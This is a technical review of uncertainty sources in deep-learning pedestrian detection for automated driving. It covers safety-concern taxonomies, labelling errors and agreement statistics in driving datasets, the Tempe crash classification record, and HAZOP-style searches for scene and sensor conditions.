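All three types of uncertainty appear here. The prior probabilities express aleatory uncertainty about what will turn up next, and the "unknown" row expresses ontological uncertainty. The "car/pedestrian" column, which is never an actual output of the classifier, expresses epistemic uncertainty. It holds the probability that the analysts cannot assign to either class because they do not know the classifier's performance well enough. For a real car, the probability of the output "car" is therefore between 0.9 and 0.95.

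The classifier reports "none" with probability 0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.1105. Unknown objects contribute 0.07 of that, so when the classifier reports "none", the chance that the object is unknown is 0.07/0.1105, or about 63%. This figure applies only when there is an object in front of the camera, because the network has no state for an empty road.

The probabilities in the "unknown" row of the printed table mistakenly add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Rescaling the row changes 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.222 and 0.778, and raises the chance of a hidden unknown object to about 66%. Adding the missing 0.1 to any one of the four outputs instead gives between 63% and 66%, so the error makes little difference.

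The 10% prior for unknown objects matters far more. If it were 1%, with cars and pedestrians still in a ratio of two to one, the printed table would give about 14% instead of 63%. A team has no obvious way to choose between these priors because it cannot count objects it has failed to think of.

Adee's (2023) thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, acknowledges this problem and extends the network to measure epistemic and ontological uncertainty separately. The ontological measure is based on expert guesses. Adee argues that this is unavoidable because uncertainty that an algorithm can quantify from data is epistemic by definition.

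The epistemic measure is easier to use. In one example from the thesis, a detector finds cars with lidar, a sensor that scans the surroundings with a laser. Experts put the probability of detecting a car between 0.5 and 0.6 when the lidar performs well, and between 0.3 and 0.5 when it performs badly. The wider range suggests that the team would learn more from tests in poor conditions than from further tests in good ones. The separate ontological measure adds nothing in this example. By definition, it cannot widen the range for any named outcome, so only the probability assigned to "unknown" expresses complete ignorance.

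### Fourteen concerns about deep networks

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), also from Bosch, starts from the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448. It defines a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in a deep neural network. For example, if developers have never trained a network on a certain type of stop sign, that gap in training is the safety concern. When such a sign appears on the road, it is the triggering condition. The network may fail to recognise it, and the car may then drive through the junction. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the error is harmless.

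They list fourteen concerns in four categories:

- **Open-world context:** nobody can specify the ODD in full detail, the data do not cover all of it, and it changes over time.
- **Data and dataset preparation:** information leaks from training data into test data, labels are poor, the data are biased, or they come from a different domain, for example from another camera or from a simulator.
- **Network characteristics:** choices made in training have side effects, the network's own uncertainty estimates are unreliable, small changes to an image can change the output (brittleness), and people cannot follow how the network reaches its result.
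- **Analysis and evaluation:** the developers' intention, the specification and the trained network diverge, performance metrics ignore which errors are dangerous, and the network's behaviour in rare cases is unknown.

The categories partly reflect who has to do the work. Abrecht and colleagues want data engineers, machine-learning engineers and safety engineers to see which concerns are theirs and where they have to cooperate.

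They keep the concerns separate from the mitigations because the concerns are similar across driving projects, whereas a team can evaluate a mitigation only for a specific system and task. The concerns and mitigations also don't correspond one to one. For example, to defend against adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to fool the network, a team can train the network on such inputs (adversarial training) or combine several sensors (sensor fusion). Sensor fusion also helps when detections flicker from one video frame to the next, and it supports uncertainty estimates. Monitoring during operation can flag unfamiliar inputs and reveal parts of the ODD that the development data did not cover.

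Mitigating one concern can aggravate another. Abrecht and colleagues note that adversarial training may worsen performance on ordinary images or make the network less robust to some other disturbances. A team that addresses the fourteen concerns one by one could therefore undo earlier work without noticing, unless it repeats the relevant tests for the other concerns after each change.

### Attempts at a common vocabulary

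Each of these papers uses its own terms, and the wider literature is no more uniform. In *Surveying uncertainty representation*, Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) reviewed seventeen works on uncertainty in cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes. They call the result a "jungle of terminology". For the "location" of uncertainty alone, they found nine definitions under five names, with 26 locations among them. They warn that what one framework calls "data uncertainty" another may call "measurement uncertainty", which makes it hard to reuse methods or compare results.

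Their unified model merges these definitions into one, with ten locations. It also separates the location of an uncertainty, where engineers observe it, from its source. A source can affect several locations, and a location can have several sources. In their autonomous-vehicle example, noise in the camera is a source of uncertainty in the camera's images. The object-recognition software downstream has its own uncertainties, from imperfect classification and from the quality of the images it receives.

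The model records many other attributes, including the type of uncertainty, how far engineers can reduce it and how much risk it carries. Teams should be careful with the numerical risk scale because its published example doesn't match its rule. The rule multiplies a probability by a severity from 1 to 10 and rescales the product to between 0 and 100. For a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 8, this gives 4, but Mäkelburg and colleagues give 40.

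*Artificial Intelligence* (DIN SPEC 92005, 2024), a specification from the German standards institute DIN, covers how to quantify uncertainty in machine learning. It devotes a clause to the sources of uncertainty in a model and sets out requirements and recommendations on topics such as calibration and overconfidence. The aleatory and epistemic types appear only in an informative annex, which is not binding. One of the specification's two use cases is traffic-sign recognition with an uncertainty wrapper, which draws on the work of Kläs's group.

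Kulaga writes in *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* that the specification is meant to help developers choose and apply such methods correctly. Kulaga works at IABG, the German company that initiated the specification, and observes that many developers still rely on uncalibrated classification scores. The specification addresses machine learning in general (the other use case is a drone landing), so a team building a pedestrian detector still needs its own list of what can go wrong on the road.

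### The categories against F1 to F7

The following table compares the three main alternatives with the seven factors. Categories are matched to factors by definition, and some placements are debatable. A few categories appear more than once because they are broader than any single factor.

| Factor | Layer | Type of uncertainty | Safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Conceptual uncertainty | None | Epistemic if the team knows of the ambiguity, otherwise ontological | Diverging intention, specification and network; limits to specifying the ODD |
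| F2 Development coverage | Model fit if examples are too few; scope compliance if the data do not represent the intended scope | Epistemic for known gaps, ontological for unforeseen situations | Incomplete coverage of the ODD; limits to specifying the ODD; biased data; unknown behaviour in rare cases |
| F3 Scene uncertainty | Data quality | Mostly aleatory for a given set of sensors | None of its own; hidden pedestrians come up under rare cases |
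| F4 Sensor properties | Data quality | Aleatory for noise, epistemic for an unmeasured calibration error | Domain mismatch if sensors differ; change over time if they age |
| F5 Labelling uncertainty | None | Aleatory for random slips, epistemic for systematic errors | Poor labels |
| F6 Model uncertainty | Model fit | Epistemic | Side effects of training; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
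| F7 Operational domain uncertainty | Scope compliance; data quality if a sensor has deteriorated | Epistemic for expected changes, ontological for unforeseen ones | Change over time; domain mismatch |
| No matching factor | None | None | Leakage between training and test data; metrics that ignore danger |

The sources in the unified model of Mäkelburg and colleagues are too general for their own column. "Noise in sensing" corresponds to F4 and "model" roughly to F6, while "environment" covers both F3 and F7. "Resources" does not clearly match any of the seven factors.

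Labelling error is the most serious omission from the three-layer model. Developers measure model fit by comparing outputs with labels, so the method depends on the labels being correct. In the stop-sign test, a model that misses 100 of 100,000 labelled signs would pass, since the limit is 148. But if the labellers had overlooked another 200 faded signs, which therefore never entered the test set, and the model missed 150 of those, the true failure rate would be 250 out of 100,200, or about 0.25%, which exceeds the target of 0.2%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible because signs that are hard for people to see are often hard for a model too. Kläs and colleagues recognise the problem and treat label correctness in their safety argument as a separate question about the quality of the test data. The data-quality layer does not cover label errors because it concerns the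 images that the model receives.

The three-layer model also does not cover ambiguous concepts. If a team has not decided whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, it has no correct output against which to calculate an error rate.

The seven factors also have gaps. If nearly identical frames from one video end up in both the training and the test data, the test score will be too high. Abrecht and colleagues treat this leakage as a separate concern, but it fits none of the seven factors well. The closest is F2, but the data could cover the whole ODD and still leak. Leakage makes the developers overconfident in the detector without making the detector worse. A metric that gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as one directly in front of the car has a similar effect. Both problems raise Burton and Herd's doubt about whether a measurement is relevant to the claim at all.

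Abrecht and colleagues have no separate concern for F3 because their list covers weaknesses of neural networks. A van that hides a child is not such a weakness, so in their scheme it is a triggering condition. A team that used only their list would need a separate catalogue of such conditions, whereas the seven factors already include them.

### Origin and kind of ignorance

The factors classify problems by where they come from, and the types by the kind of ignorance involved, so neither classification can replace the other. Because of this difference, the table's "type" column needs more qualifications than the others.

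The daylight detector may miss a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun for either of two reasons, which a passenger could not tell apart. If the developers recorded too few such scenes, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more recordings should help. If glare overexposed the image so badly that it contains no trace of the pedestrian, more recordings with the same camera will not help.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) defines aleatory uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance that remains in the true answer Y when the input x and the true relationship between x and Y are both known. All other uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose that 10% of all overexposed images of a certain kind have a pedestrian behind the glare. If Y is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A million more such images would confirm the 10%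 figure but would not reduce this variance.

Adding a radar changes x. If its signal raises the probability of a pedestrian from 10% to 99%, the variance falls to about 0.01. The uncertainty is irreducible with the camera alone, but the radar reduces it. Gruber and colleagues conclude that one can distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty only relative to a particular model and its data. They also argue that many sources of uncertainty, such as measurement errors and missing variables, do not divide neatly into the two types.

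Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from different assumptions about what can be changed. Mäkelburg and colleagues classify the uncertainty from dust on a camera or a partly hidden scene as epistemic, because a better camera position could reduce it. Abrecht and colleagues follow a common usage in machine learning, where aleatory uncertainty comes from the data and epistemic uncertainty from the model. Under that usage, the uncertainty from dust on the lens would probably be aleatory. Both classifications are defensible, since the first treats the camera's position as adjustable and the second takes the image as given.

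The type of uncertainty is still worth knowing because it indicates whether more data will help, which matters to a developer with a fixed labelling budget. Gruber and colleagues report an experiment by other researchers on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label next. Choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than choosing at random, while adding examples with high aleatory uncertainty did not help.

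In the entries for the daylight detector, the factor therefore belongs under "source", and the type should guide the choice of "mitigation". Both are needed because a reader who saw only "epistemic uncertainty" would not know whether to review the definition of a pedestrian, record more scenes or retrain the network, and one who saw only "F3" would not know whether recording more scenes was worth the money.

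### Whether any list can be complete

If a safety case works through a list of sources of uncertainty, a reviewer can object that the list may be incomplete. Czarnecki and Salay do not claim to have found every factor, and none of the alternative classifications removes that doubt.

Some classifications are formally exhaustive. Every image comes from either inside or outside the intended scope, and every image from inside is either of good quality or not. Likewise, if epistemic uncertainty is everything that is not aleatory, the two types cover all cases. But these schemes are complete only because they include a category for everything else, which gives engineers little idea of what to look for. The category "outside the scope", for example, does not help them think of electric scooters. The division into layers is also complete only for the model's inputs, so it can miss wrong labels.

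Lists of specific causes are better guides for a search, but they tend to grow. The list by Abrecht and colleagues developed from an earlier list of nine concerns. After discussions with other specialists, they kept six of these, expanded the other three into six and added two new ones. One of the new concerns covers the side effects of training, which the earlier work had treated as a black box. Nothing suggests that fourteen is the final number. Mäkelburg and colleagues say that their list of sources is not exhaustive, and they leave the search for more sources in each field to future work.

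A missing entry can distort the estimates for the listed entries. Adee studied a lidar system for detecting vehicles. Experts first listed the factors they expected to cause missed vehicles, including occlusion, reflections and weather. A statistical search of the data then found one they had left out, traffic density. Dense traffic affects how often vehicles hide one another and also affects the miss rate in other ways. For one area around the car, the estimated probability of missing a largely hidden vehicle was 0.79 before Adee corrected for traffic density and 0.95 afterwards. With an acceptance limit of 0.8, the uncorrected estimate would have led the team to wrongly accept the system's performance in that area.

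Even the corrected analysis may be incomplete. Adee concedes that a missing third variable might explain the apparent effect of traffic density, and that it remains difficult to show that such a model is complete. The statistical search could detect only factors that the recordings contained information about, such as traffic density.

The objection is not fatal, because ISO 21448 does not require a safety case to prove that its list is complete. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and monitoring in the field to check the risk estimate and find new risks. The same applies to driving systems without neural networks. An incomplete list is therefore an assurance deficit, which a team has to record and keep under review. Showing that the remaining risk is acceptable is harder, because any figure for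 it depends on guesses like the 10% prior for unknown objects.

Monitoring turns ontological uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Adee cites Volvo's self-driving cars, whose system for detecting large animals could not handle kangaroos in Australia because of the way they move. No list of triggering conditions would have included kangaroos before anyone had thought of them, but once Volvo discovered the problem, they became a known gap in coverage under F2. Engineers could then collect recordings of kangaroos and measure how many the system missed.

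## Ambiguous concepts and labelling errors

Disagreement between labellers can come from an unclear definition (F1) or from mistakes (F5), and the two need different remedies. Clarifying the definition does not fix mistakes such as clicking the wrong button, while relabelling under an unclear definition will mostly reproduce the same disagreements. A team therefore has to look at the pattern of disagreement as well as the amount.

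### Measuring disagreement

The raw percentage of agreement overstates how well labellers agree, because two people choosing at random would also agree on some images. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two labellers, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Full agreement gives κ = 1, and agreement at chance level gives κ = 0.

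In the earlier example, two labellers disagreed on 60 of 200 images of people with bicycles. Suppose their answers break down like this (invented figures):

| | B: pedestrian | B: cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian | 90 | 50 |
| A: cyclist | 10 | 50 |

The two labellers agree on 140 images, so p_o is 0.7. Labeller A chooses "pedestrian" for 70% of the images and B for 50%, so p_e = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. This gives κ = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

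Kappa alone does not show why the labellers disagree. If the 60 disagreements had split 30 to 30, κ would be 0.375, which is almost the same. But in the table, A chose "pedestrian" and B "cyclist" in 50 of the 60 cases. If both labellers made random slips at the same rate, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a million. They are probably applying different rules, which suggests that the concept is ambiguous.

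The team can check this by having both people label the same images again a few weeks later, without seeing their first answers. If A again chooses "pedestrian" for pushed bicycles and B again chooses "cyclist", each is following a rule. A labeller who contradicts their own earlier answer either made a mistake or could not see the person in the image well. Knowing how far away each person was and how much of them was hidden helps to separate these two cases. Czarnecki and Salay therefore want labellers to record such features along with the object, which makes labelling more expensive.

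A more serious limitation for object detection is that kappa cannot account for a pedestrian whom neither labeller marked, because it compares judgements about objects that both labellers considered.

### What datasets count as a pedestrian

Published driving datasets define pedestrians carefully but differently. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016) had labellers classify people by how they move. A "person" is someone who would mainly rely on their legs to move, including anyone pushing a bicycle. A "rider" relies on a device, and this class groups wheelchair users with motorcyclists, skateboarders and people on horseback. Labellers can usually apply this test to a single image, which should keep disagreement low. However, the rider class is awkward for a driving system because it mixes people moving at walking pace with people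 moving at the speed of traffic.

*nuScenes* (2020) annotates 23 classes and reduces them to ten for its detection benchmark by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers become "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices become "void", which excludes them from the task. These decisions depended on similarity as well as rarity. According to *data card nuScenes*, the dataset has 503 boxes for wheelchairs and 727 for police officers, compared with 208,240 for adults. Police officers were kept because they were judged similar enough to other pedestrians.

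As a result, a detector could miss every wheelchair user in the benchmark without lowering its score. Moving the 503 boxes into the pedestrian class would barely help, because that class has about 220,000 boxes and missing all 503 would raise its overall miss rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Developers need a separate miss rate for wheelchair users to detect this failure.

Other datasets label such groups separately. *Argoverse 2*, a page in the documentation for the py123d software library, lists separate classes for pedestrians, wheelchairs, strollers, bicyclists and wheeled riders. Developers can merge fine classes later, but they cannot split a merged class without going back to the images. *Mixed Signals* (2025) has a class for electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways, and defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot, which, read literally, excludes wheelchair users.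 A team that trains one detector on several of these datasets will be using contradictory labels unless it first maps every class to the team's own definitions.

### The Tempe crash

How a system handles its categories can matter as much as the categories themselves. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's data to reconstruct how it had classified her. The system could classify an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

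| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
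| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her early and tracked her until the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the category changed, the system discarded her previous positions and with them the evidence that she was crossing the road. It then relied on assumptions tied to the new category, predicting that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane and treating "other" objects as stationary.

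Even the correct category might not have been enough. The system's possible goals for pedestrians did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it classified them as a pedestrian continuously. Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers, because its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators told investigators they occasionally encountered people crossing midblock. Czarnecki and Salay use a definition of a pedestrian that covers anyone on foot in the road, but Uber's design in effect assumed that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. After the crash, Uber added jaywalking as a possible goal and changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its category changes.

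The crash is weaker evidence about labelling, because the sequence of categories does not show whether training labels, darkness or something else caused the classifier to fail. The crash also had causes outside perception. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and the system was designed to hold back emergency braking for one second. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

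### Making the concept less ambiguous

The obvious remedy is a written definition with edge cases, each with an example image and a ruling. The team should test it on a small batch before the main labelling begins. In the bicycle example, a ruling on pushed bicycles reduced the disagreements from 60 to 12. If those 12 split seven to five and each labeller chooses "pedestrian" for about two thirds of the images, κ rises from 0.4 to 0.86, and the remaining disagreements look like slips.

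No list of edge cases is complete, so labellers need a way to flag people who don't fit any of them. If the list is very long, labellers will forget some of the rulings, and part of the conceptual uncertainty then returns as labelling uncertainty.

Labellers can also agree perfectly on a bad definition. If the instructions clearly tell them to leave out wheelchair users, κ may be close to 1 while the detector learns nothing about wheelchair users. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd call this kind of difference between the intended and specified functions a "semantic gap". Agreement statistics do not measure it, so the definition also needs expert review. The reviewers should ask the planning engineers how the software predicts the movement of road users in each category. Asking this at Uber could have exposed the assumption about crosswalks,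 though reviewers who share the developers' assumptions may still fail to ask.

A more radical option is to simplify the requirement to "detect every obstacle in the vehicle's path". The detector would not have to decide whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. However, Uber's system did detect an object for more than five seconds, and the simpler requirement would not have prevented it from treating that object as stationary. The requirement therefore has to cover the object's movement too, or the planner has to assume that an unclassified object could move into the car's path. The word "obstacle" is also somewhat ambiguous, so the team still has to decide whether it includes a plastic bag or a flattened cardboard box.

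### Error rates in driving datasets

The largest recent study of label errors covers two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two general image collections. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had labellers mark every object with a point in three rounds, each time adding whatever earlier rounds had missed. Other labellers drew a box for each point, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each box. The share of answers for a class became its probability, p. The team compared the result with the original labels and counted three kinds of error, as percentages of the number of original labels:

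| Error | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, clear objects | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,229 (3.6%) |
| Misaligned box | 7,167 (18.1%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 1,318 (2.1%) |
| Wrong class | 1,026 (2.6%) | 479 (1.2%) | 85 (0.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

"All objects" have p of at least 0.5. "Clear objects" have p of at least 0.8 and are at least 40 pixels tall. The Cityscapes figures for misaligned boxes and wrong classes are probably too low, because the team fully re-annotated only the 500 validation images and just added missing objects to the 2,975 training images.

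The 57.4% for KITTI includes all visible objects in "don't care" regions, where the original labellers did not mark individual objects. Many of the other missing objects are tiny, so most of the figure does not reflect carelessness. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main type of label error in all four collections, but this depends on the threshold. Among clear objects in KITTI, misaligned boxes are more than twice as common as missing ones.

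The figures for clear objects are more relevant to the daylight detector. With a camera whose focal length is 720 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at about 31 metres (720 × 1.7/40). The detector has to find pedestrians from more than 21 metres away, so most of the people it must detect for the vehicle to stop in time would be above the 40-pixel size limit.

These figures cover all road users. For pedestrians alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study by members of the same team, found 228 unlabelled pedestrians and 156 inaccurate boxes in 1,497 KITTI images. The number of unlabelled pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683, depending on the minimum size and the probability threshold. A team that reports a label-error rate should therefore state both thresholds.

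### Why unmarked pedestrians are the dangerous case

Suppose the daylight detector's test set contains 10,000 annotated pedestrians and the detector misses 300 of them, a measured miss rate of 3.0%. An auditor searches a random tenth of the recordings and finds 15 pedestrians the labellers never marked, which suggests about 150 in the whole set. If the detector missed all 150, the true miss rate is (300 + 150)/(10,000 + 150), or 4.4%. If it found all of them, the rate is 300/10,150, or about 3.0%. Correcting for the unmarked pedestrians can therefore raise the miss rate substantially but barely lower it.

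With 15 finds in a tenth of the data, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 150 unmarked pedestrians runs from about 84 to 247. The upper end gives a worst-case miss rate of 5.3%. The team can narrow the range by checking how many of the 15 the detector found. It should not assume that the detector found 97% of them, as it did for the annotated pedestrians, because the objects that Penquitt and colleagues found missing from the original labels were mainly small, partly hidden or densely packed.

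Missing labels are harder to notice than other label errors. A pedestrian labelled "cyclist" still has a box, so the test records a miss if the detector finds nothing there and a wrong class if it reports a pedestrian. In either case, an engineer can check the image. If both the labeller and the detector overlook a pedestrian, the test records no error. If the detector finds a pedestrian the labeller missed, the test counts the detection as a false positive. A developer who responds by raising the detection threshold will make the detector miss more people.

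Unmarked people also harm training, because training normally treats every unmarked area as background and the detector can learn to ignore people like them. Some of Penquitt and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They scored detectors by average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because many of its supposed false detections were real objects. Penquitt and colleagues report that model rankings stay largely stable across the four collections, but on KITTI the new labels put Grounding DINO ahead of RT-DETR-L.

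Differences in how people drew the labelled boxes may account for part of the drop in RT-DETR-L's score, because the metric also penalises predicted boxes that don't overlap closely with the labels. The drop therefore does not prove that the model learned to ignore unmarked objects.

### Finding and preventing label errors

Repeated labelling works well against independent mistakes. If three labellers each independently choose the wrong class 5% of the time, a majority vote is wrong in 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ of cases, or about 0.7%. Repeated labelling does not help if all three misunderstand the definition in the same way. It is also expensive, since eleven answers for each of the 63,348 objects in the new KITTI labels come to almost 700,000 answers.

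Voting on existing boxes cannot add a missing one, so repeated labelling must also include searching the images again. If two people search independently, the overlap between their labels can be used to estimate how many objects both missed. Suppose one marks 9,500 pedestrians, the other marks 9,400, and 9,000 of these are the same people. The second labeller found 9,000 of the first one's 9,500, or 94.7%. If the second labeller found the same share of all pedestrians, there are 9,400/0.947, or about 9,920, in total. Together the two marked 9,900, so about 20 are missing. This estimate is usually too low because the same pedestrians, such as those in deep shadow, tend to be hard for both labellers to see.

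In an audit, experts search a random sample of images for errors. Penquitt and colleagues audited their own labels using 600 KITTI images and the 500 Cityscapes validation images. Their elaborate labelling process had reduced the share of visible objects without a label from 41.5% to 11.6% for KITTI and from 11.1% to 3.8% for Cityscapes. A weakness of the audit is that only one expert examined each image and nobody measured how many objects the experts overlooked.

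An audit must sample images or stretches of recording, because auditors who check only existing boxes can find wrong classes and badly drawn boxes but not unmarked pedestrians. The sample should also include enough examples of rare groups. Burton and Herd warn that labellers' unconscious bias can concentrate errors in particular classes. An overall error rate of 1% could hide a much higher rate for wheelchair users.

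Automated error search directs reviewers to suspicious labels. The simplest method runs a detector over the labelled images and ranks the detections that match no label by the detector's confidence. Penquitt and colleagues tested this method and three more elaborate ones on the real errors they had found, and the simplest performed best. On KITTI, 57% of the places it flagged were real errors, and it found 62% of all errors. On Cityscapes, the figures were 28% and 44%. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on errors they already knew about. Reviewing every unmatched detection would have found almost all the errors, but fewer than 2% of the detections were real errors.

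This kind of search is worst at finding the most dangerous errors, such as a pedestrian whom the labeller overlooked and the detector barely detects. Such a pedestrian will be far down the ranked list, if there at all. Searching with a different detector helps only if it has different weaknesses.

*AutoVDC* (2025) uses vision-language models to search for errors instead. In KITTI it found 39 incorrect annotations, including badly placed boxes, vans labelled "car" and boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera. All 39 were existing annotations, so this result does not show whether the method can find pedestrians that were never annotated.

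Automatic labelling replaces human slips with a model's systematic errors, and running the same software twice will usually not reveal them. If developers also test their detector against automatic labels, they measure only how well two models agree.

Teams therefore compare automatic labels with a smaller set that people have verified. Waymo lists a dataset of pedestrian movements with automatic labels for points on the body, which its makers validated only against sparse human-verified labels. The verified labels can themselves be biased, because people who check a proposed label tend to accept it. When Penquitt and colleagues compared answers given with and without a proposed class, the proposal raised that class's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points for Cityscapes and 16.8 points for kitchen objects in one of the general collections. They found no such effect for KITTI.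 For a safety argument, at least part of the verified set should come from people who label the images without seeing the software's output.

Errors in human labels and errors in automatic labels need separate records. Assadi, Kovaceva and colleagues distinguish the two in *Collaborative Approach to Sensor Perception Modelling (SENSI)* and apply the same metrics to both. In the first half of their two-year project, they found error patterns that vary with weather, lighting, road type and object class. A team that has checked its automatic labels only in clear weather should therefore not assume they are as accurate in rain.

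Simulated images avoid most labelling errors because the software that generates a scene also records where every pedestrian is. Burton and Herd point out that developers must then show that the images resemble the real operating environment closely enough, so the uncertainty moves from the labels to the choice of data.

### Entries for the daylight detector

The following entry for conceptual uncertainty concerns wheelchair users, with invented figures:

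| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F1: the definition of a pedestrian does not state whether it includes wheelchair users. |
| Measure | Two labellers disagree on 25 of 60 wheelchair users. In 23 of these cases, the same labeller chose "rider". |
| Mitigation | The team adds wheelchair users to the pedestrian class, relabels all 60 and reports a separate miss rate for them. |
| What remains | Sixty people are too few for a reliable miss rate. Even if the detector finds all of them, the true rate could be as high as 4.9% (95% confidence). |
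| Claim affected | The detector misses no more than the permitted share of pedestrians, including wheelchair users. |

The entry for labelling uncertainty continues the example of the 150 unmarked pedestrians. It assumes that a second search finds 110 of them and that the detector had missed 50 of those:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F5: labellers overlooked some pedestrians in the test recordings. |
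| Measure | An audit of a random tenth of the recordings finds 15 unmarked pedestrians, which suggests about 150 in the whole set. |
| Mitigation | A second labeller searches all the images and adds 110 pedestrians. The team then repeats the test. |
| What remains | About 40 pedestrians are probably still unmarked. The measured miss rate rises from 3.0% to 3.5%, and the worst case falls from 4.4% to 3.8%. |
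| Claim affected | The detector misses no more than the permitted share of pedestrians. |

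## Scene and sensor conditions

Scene conditions (F3) and sensor properties (F4) can keep some of the information a detector needs out of the recording. A parked van can hide a child completely, and a distant adult may cover too few pixels to be recognisable. Labelling errors are different, because a labeller can overlook a pedestrian who is in plain view. A team therefore has to find out where the information is lost before choosing a remedy.

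### Where information disappears

*CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, describes computer vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, travels through a medium such as clear air or fog, strikes one or more objects and reaches the observer, whose optics and electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. Each step can reduce or distort the information, and the paper assigns every problem to the step where it first occurs. In Czarnecki and Salay's terms, losses before the lens belong to F3, losses in the optics and electronics to F4, and losses in a learned algorithm to F6.

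Distance and occlusion are the simplest scene conditions. At twice the distance, a person covers a quarter as many pixels, and a parked car may block half of those. Dim light leaves a weak signal, a low sun can overexpose the image, and rain and fog scatter light on its way to the camera. Clutter makes the outline of even a fully visible person hard to pick out, as when someone stands in front of a crowded shop window.

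The sensor's resolution determines how many pixels a person covers, and its noise hides faint contrasts. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, add that colour cameras, unlike human eyes, work poorly in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. Placement matters because a camera at roof height can see over a parked car that would block the view from the bumper.

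Small calibration errors can cause large errors in estimated distance. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above a flat road estimates a pedestrian's distance from the point where their feet touch the ground. At 33 m, that point is 2.6° below the camera's horizontal. If the camera tilts by 0.2° from its calibrated position, the estimate becomes 31 m or 36 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. Such a tilt can also develop in service, long after calibration.

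When a detector misses a pedestrian, the team can show the same image to a person or to another detector. If either finds the pedestrian, the information was in the image, so the fault lies in the first detector's training data or model (F2 or F6). If neither does, the information is probably missing, although they could all share a weakness. The team can then record again from the same spot with a sharper camera to check whether the sensor was the limit.

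Weather labels alone do not fully describe scene and sensor conditions. *RAF* (2026) sorts the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a driving dataset recorded in varied weather, by the state of the camera images. The view is clear in 21 sequences and partly obscured in 28. In the remaining nine, snow, rain or fog covers the whole image and no objects are visible, so retraining a camera-only detector would not help with them.

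### Searching for conditions with guide words

Engineers who list such conditions from experience tend to list the ones they have already met. The chemical industry faced the same problem and developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, experts combine each property of a plant, such as the pressure in a pipe, with guide words such as "more" or "less" and ask what each combination would mean.

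Zendel and colleagues applied this method to their model of vision. They split the model into seven locations, among them the light sources, the medium and the camera's electronics, and described the locations with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked through each location, and the work took a year. It produced 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings. The checklist has since grown to over 1,000 entries, according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

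Molloy and McDermid start from the other end. They apply the guide words to what the perception system reports and then look for causes. The same word therefore prompts a different question in each method:

| Guide word | Example of a cause in CV-HAZOP | Error in the report, for Molloy and McDermid |
|---|---|---|
| No | A surface reflects no light. | The system misses a relevant object. |
| More | A light is stronger than expected and overexposes objects. | The system reports several objects that are not relevant. |
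| As well as | Two lights shine on the same object. | The system reports an object that is not there. |
| Part of | One object hides part of another. | The system misses an object that is there. |
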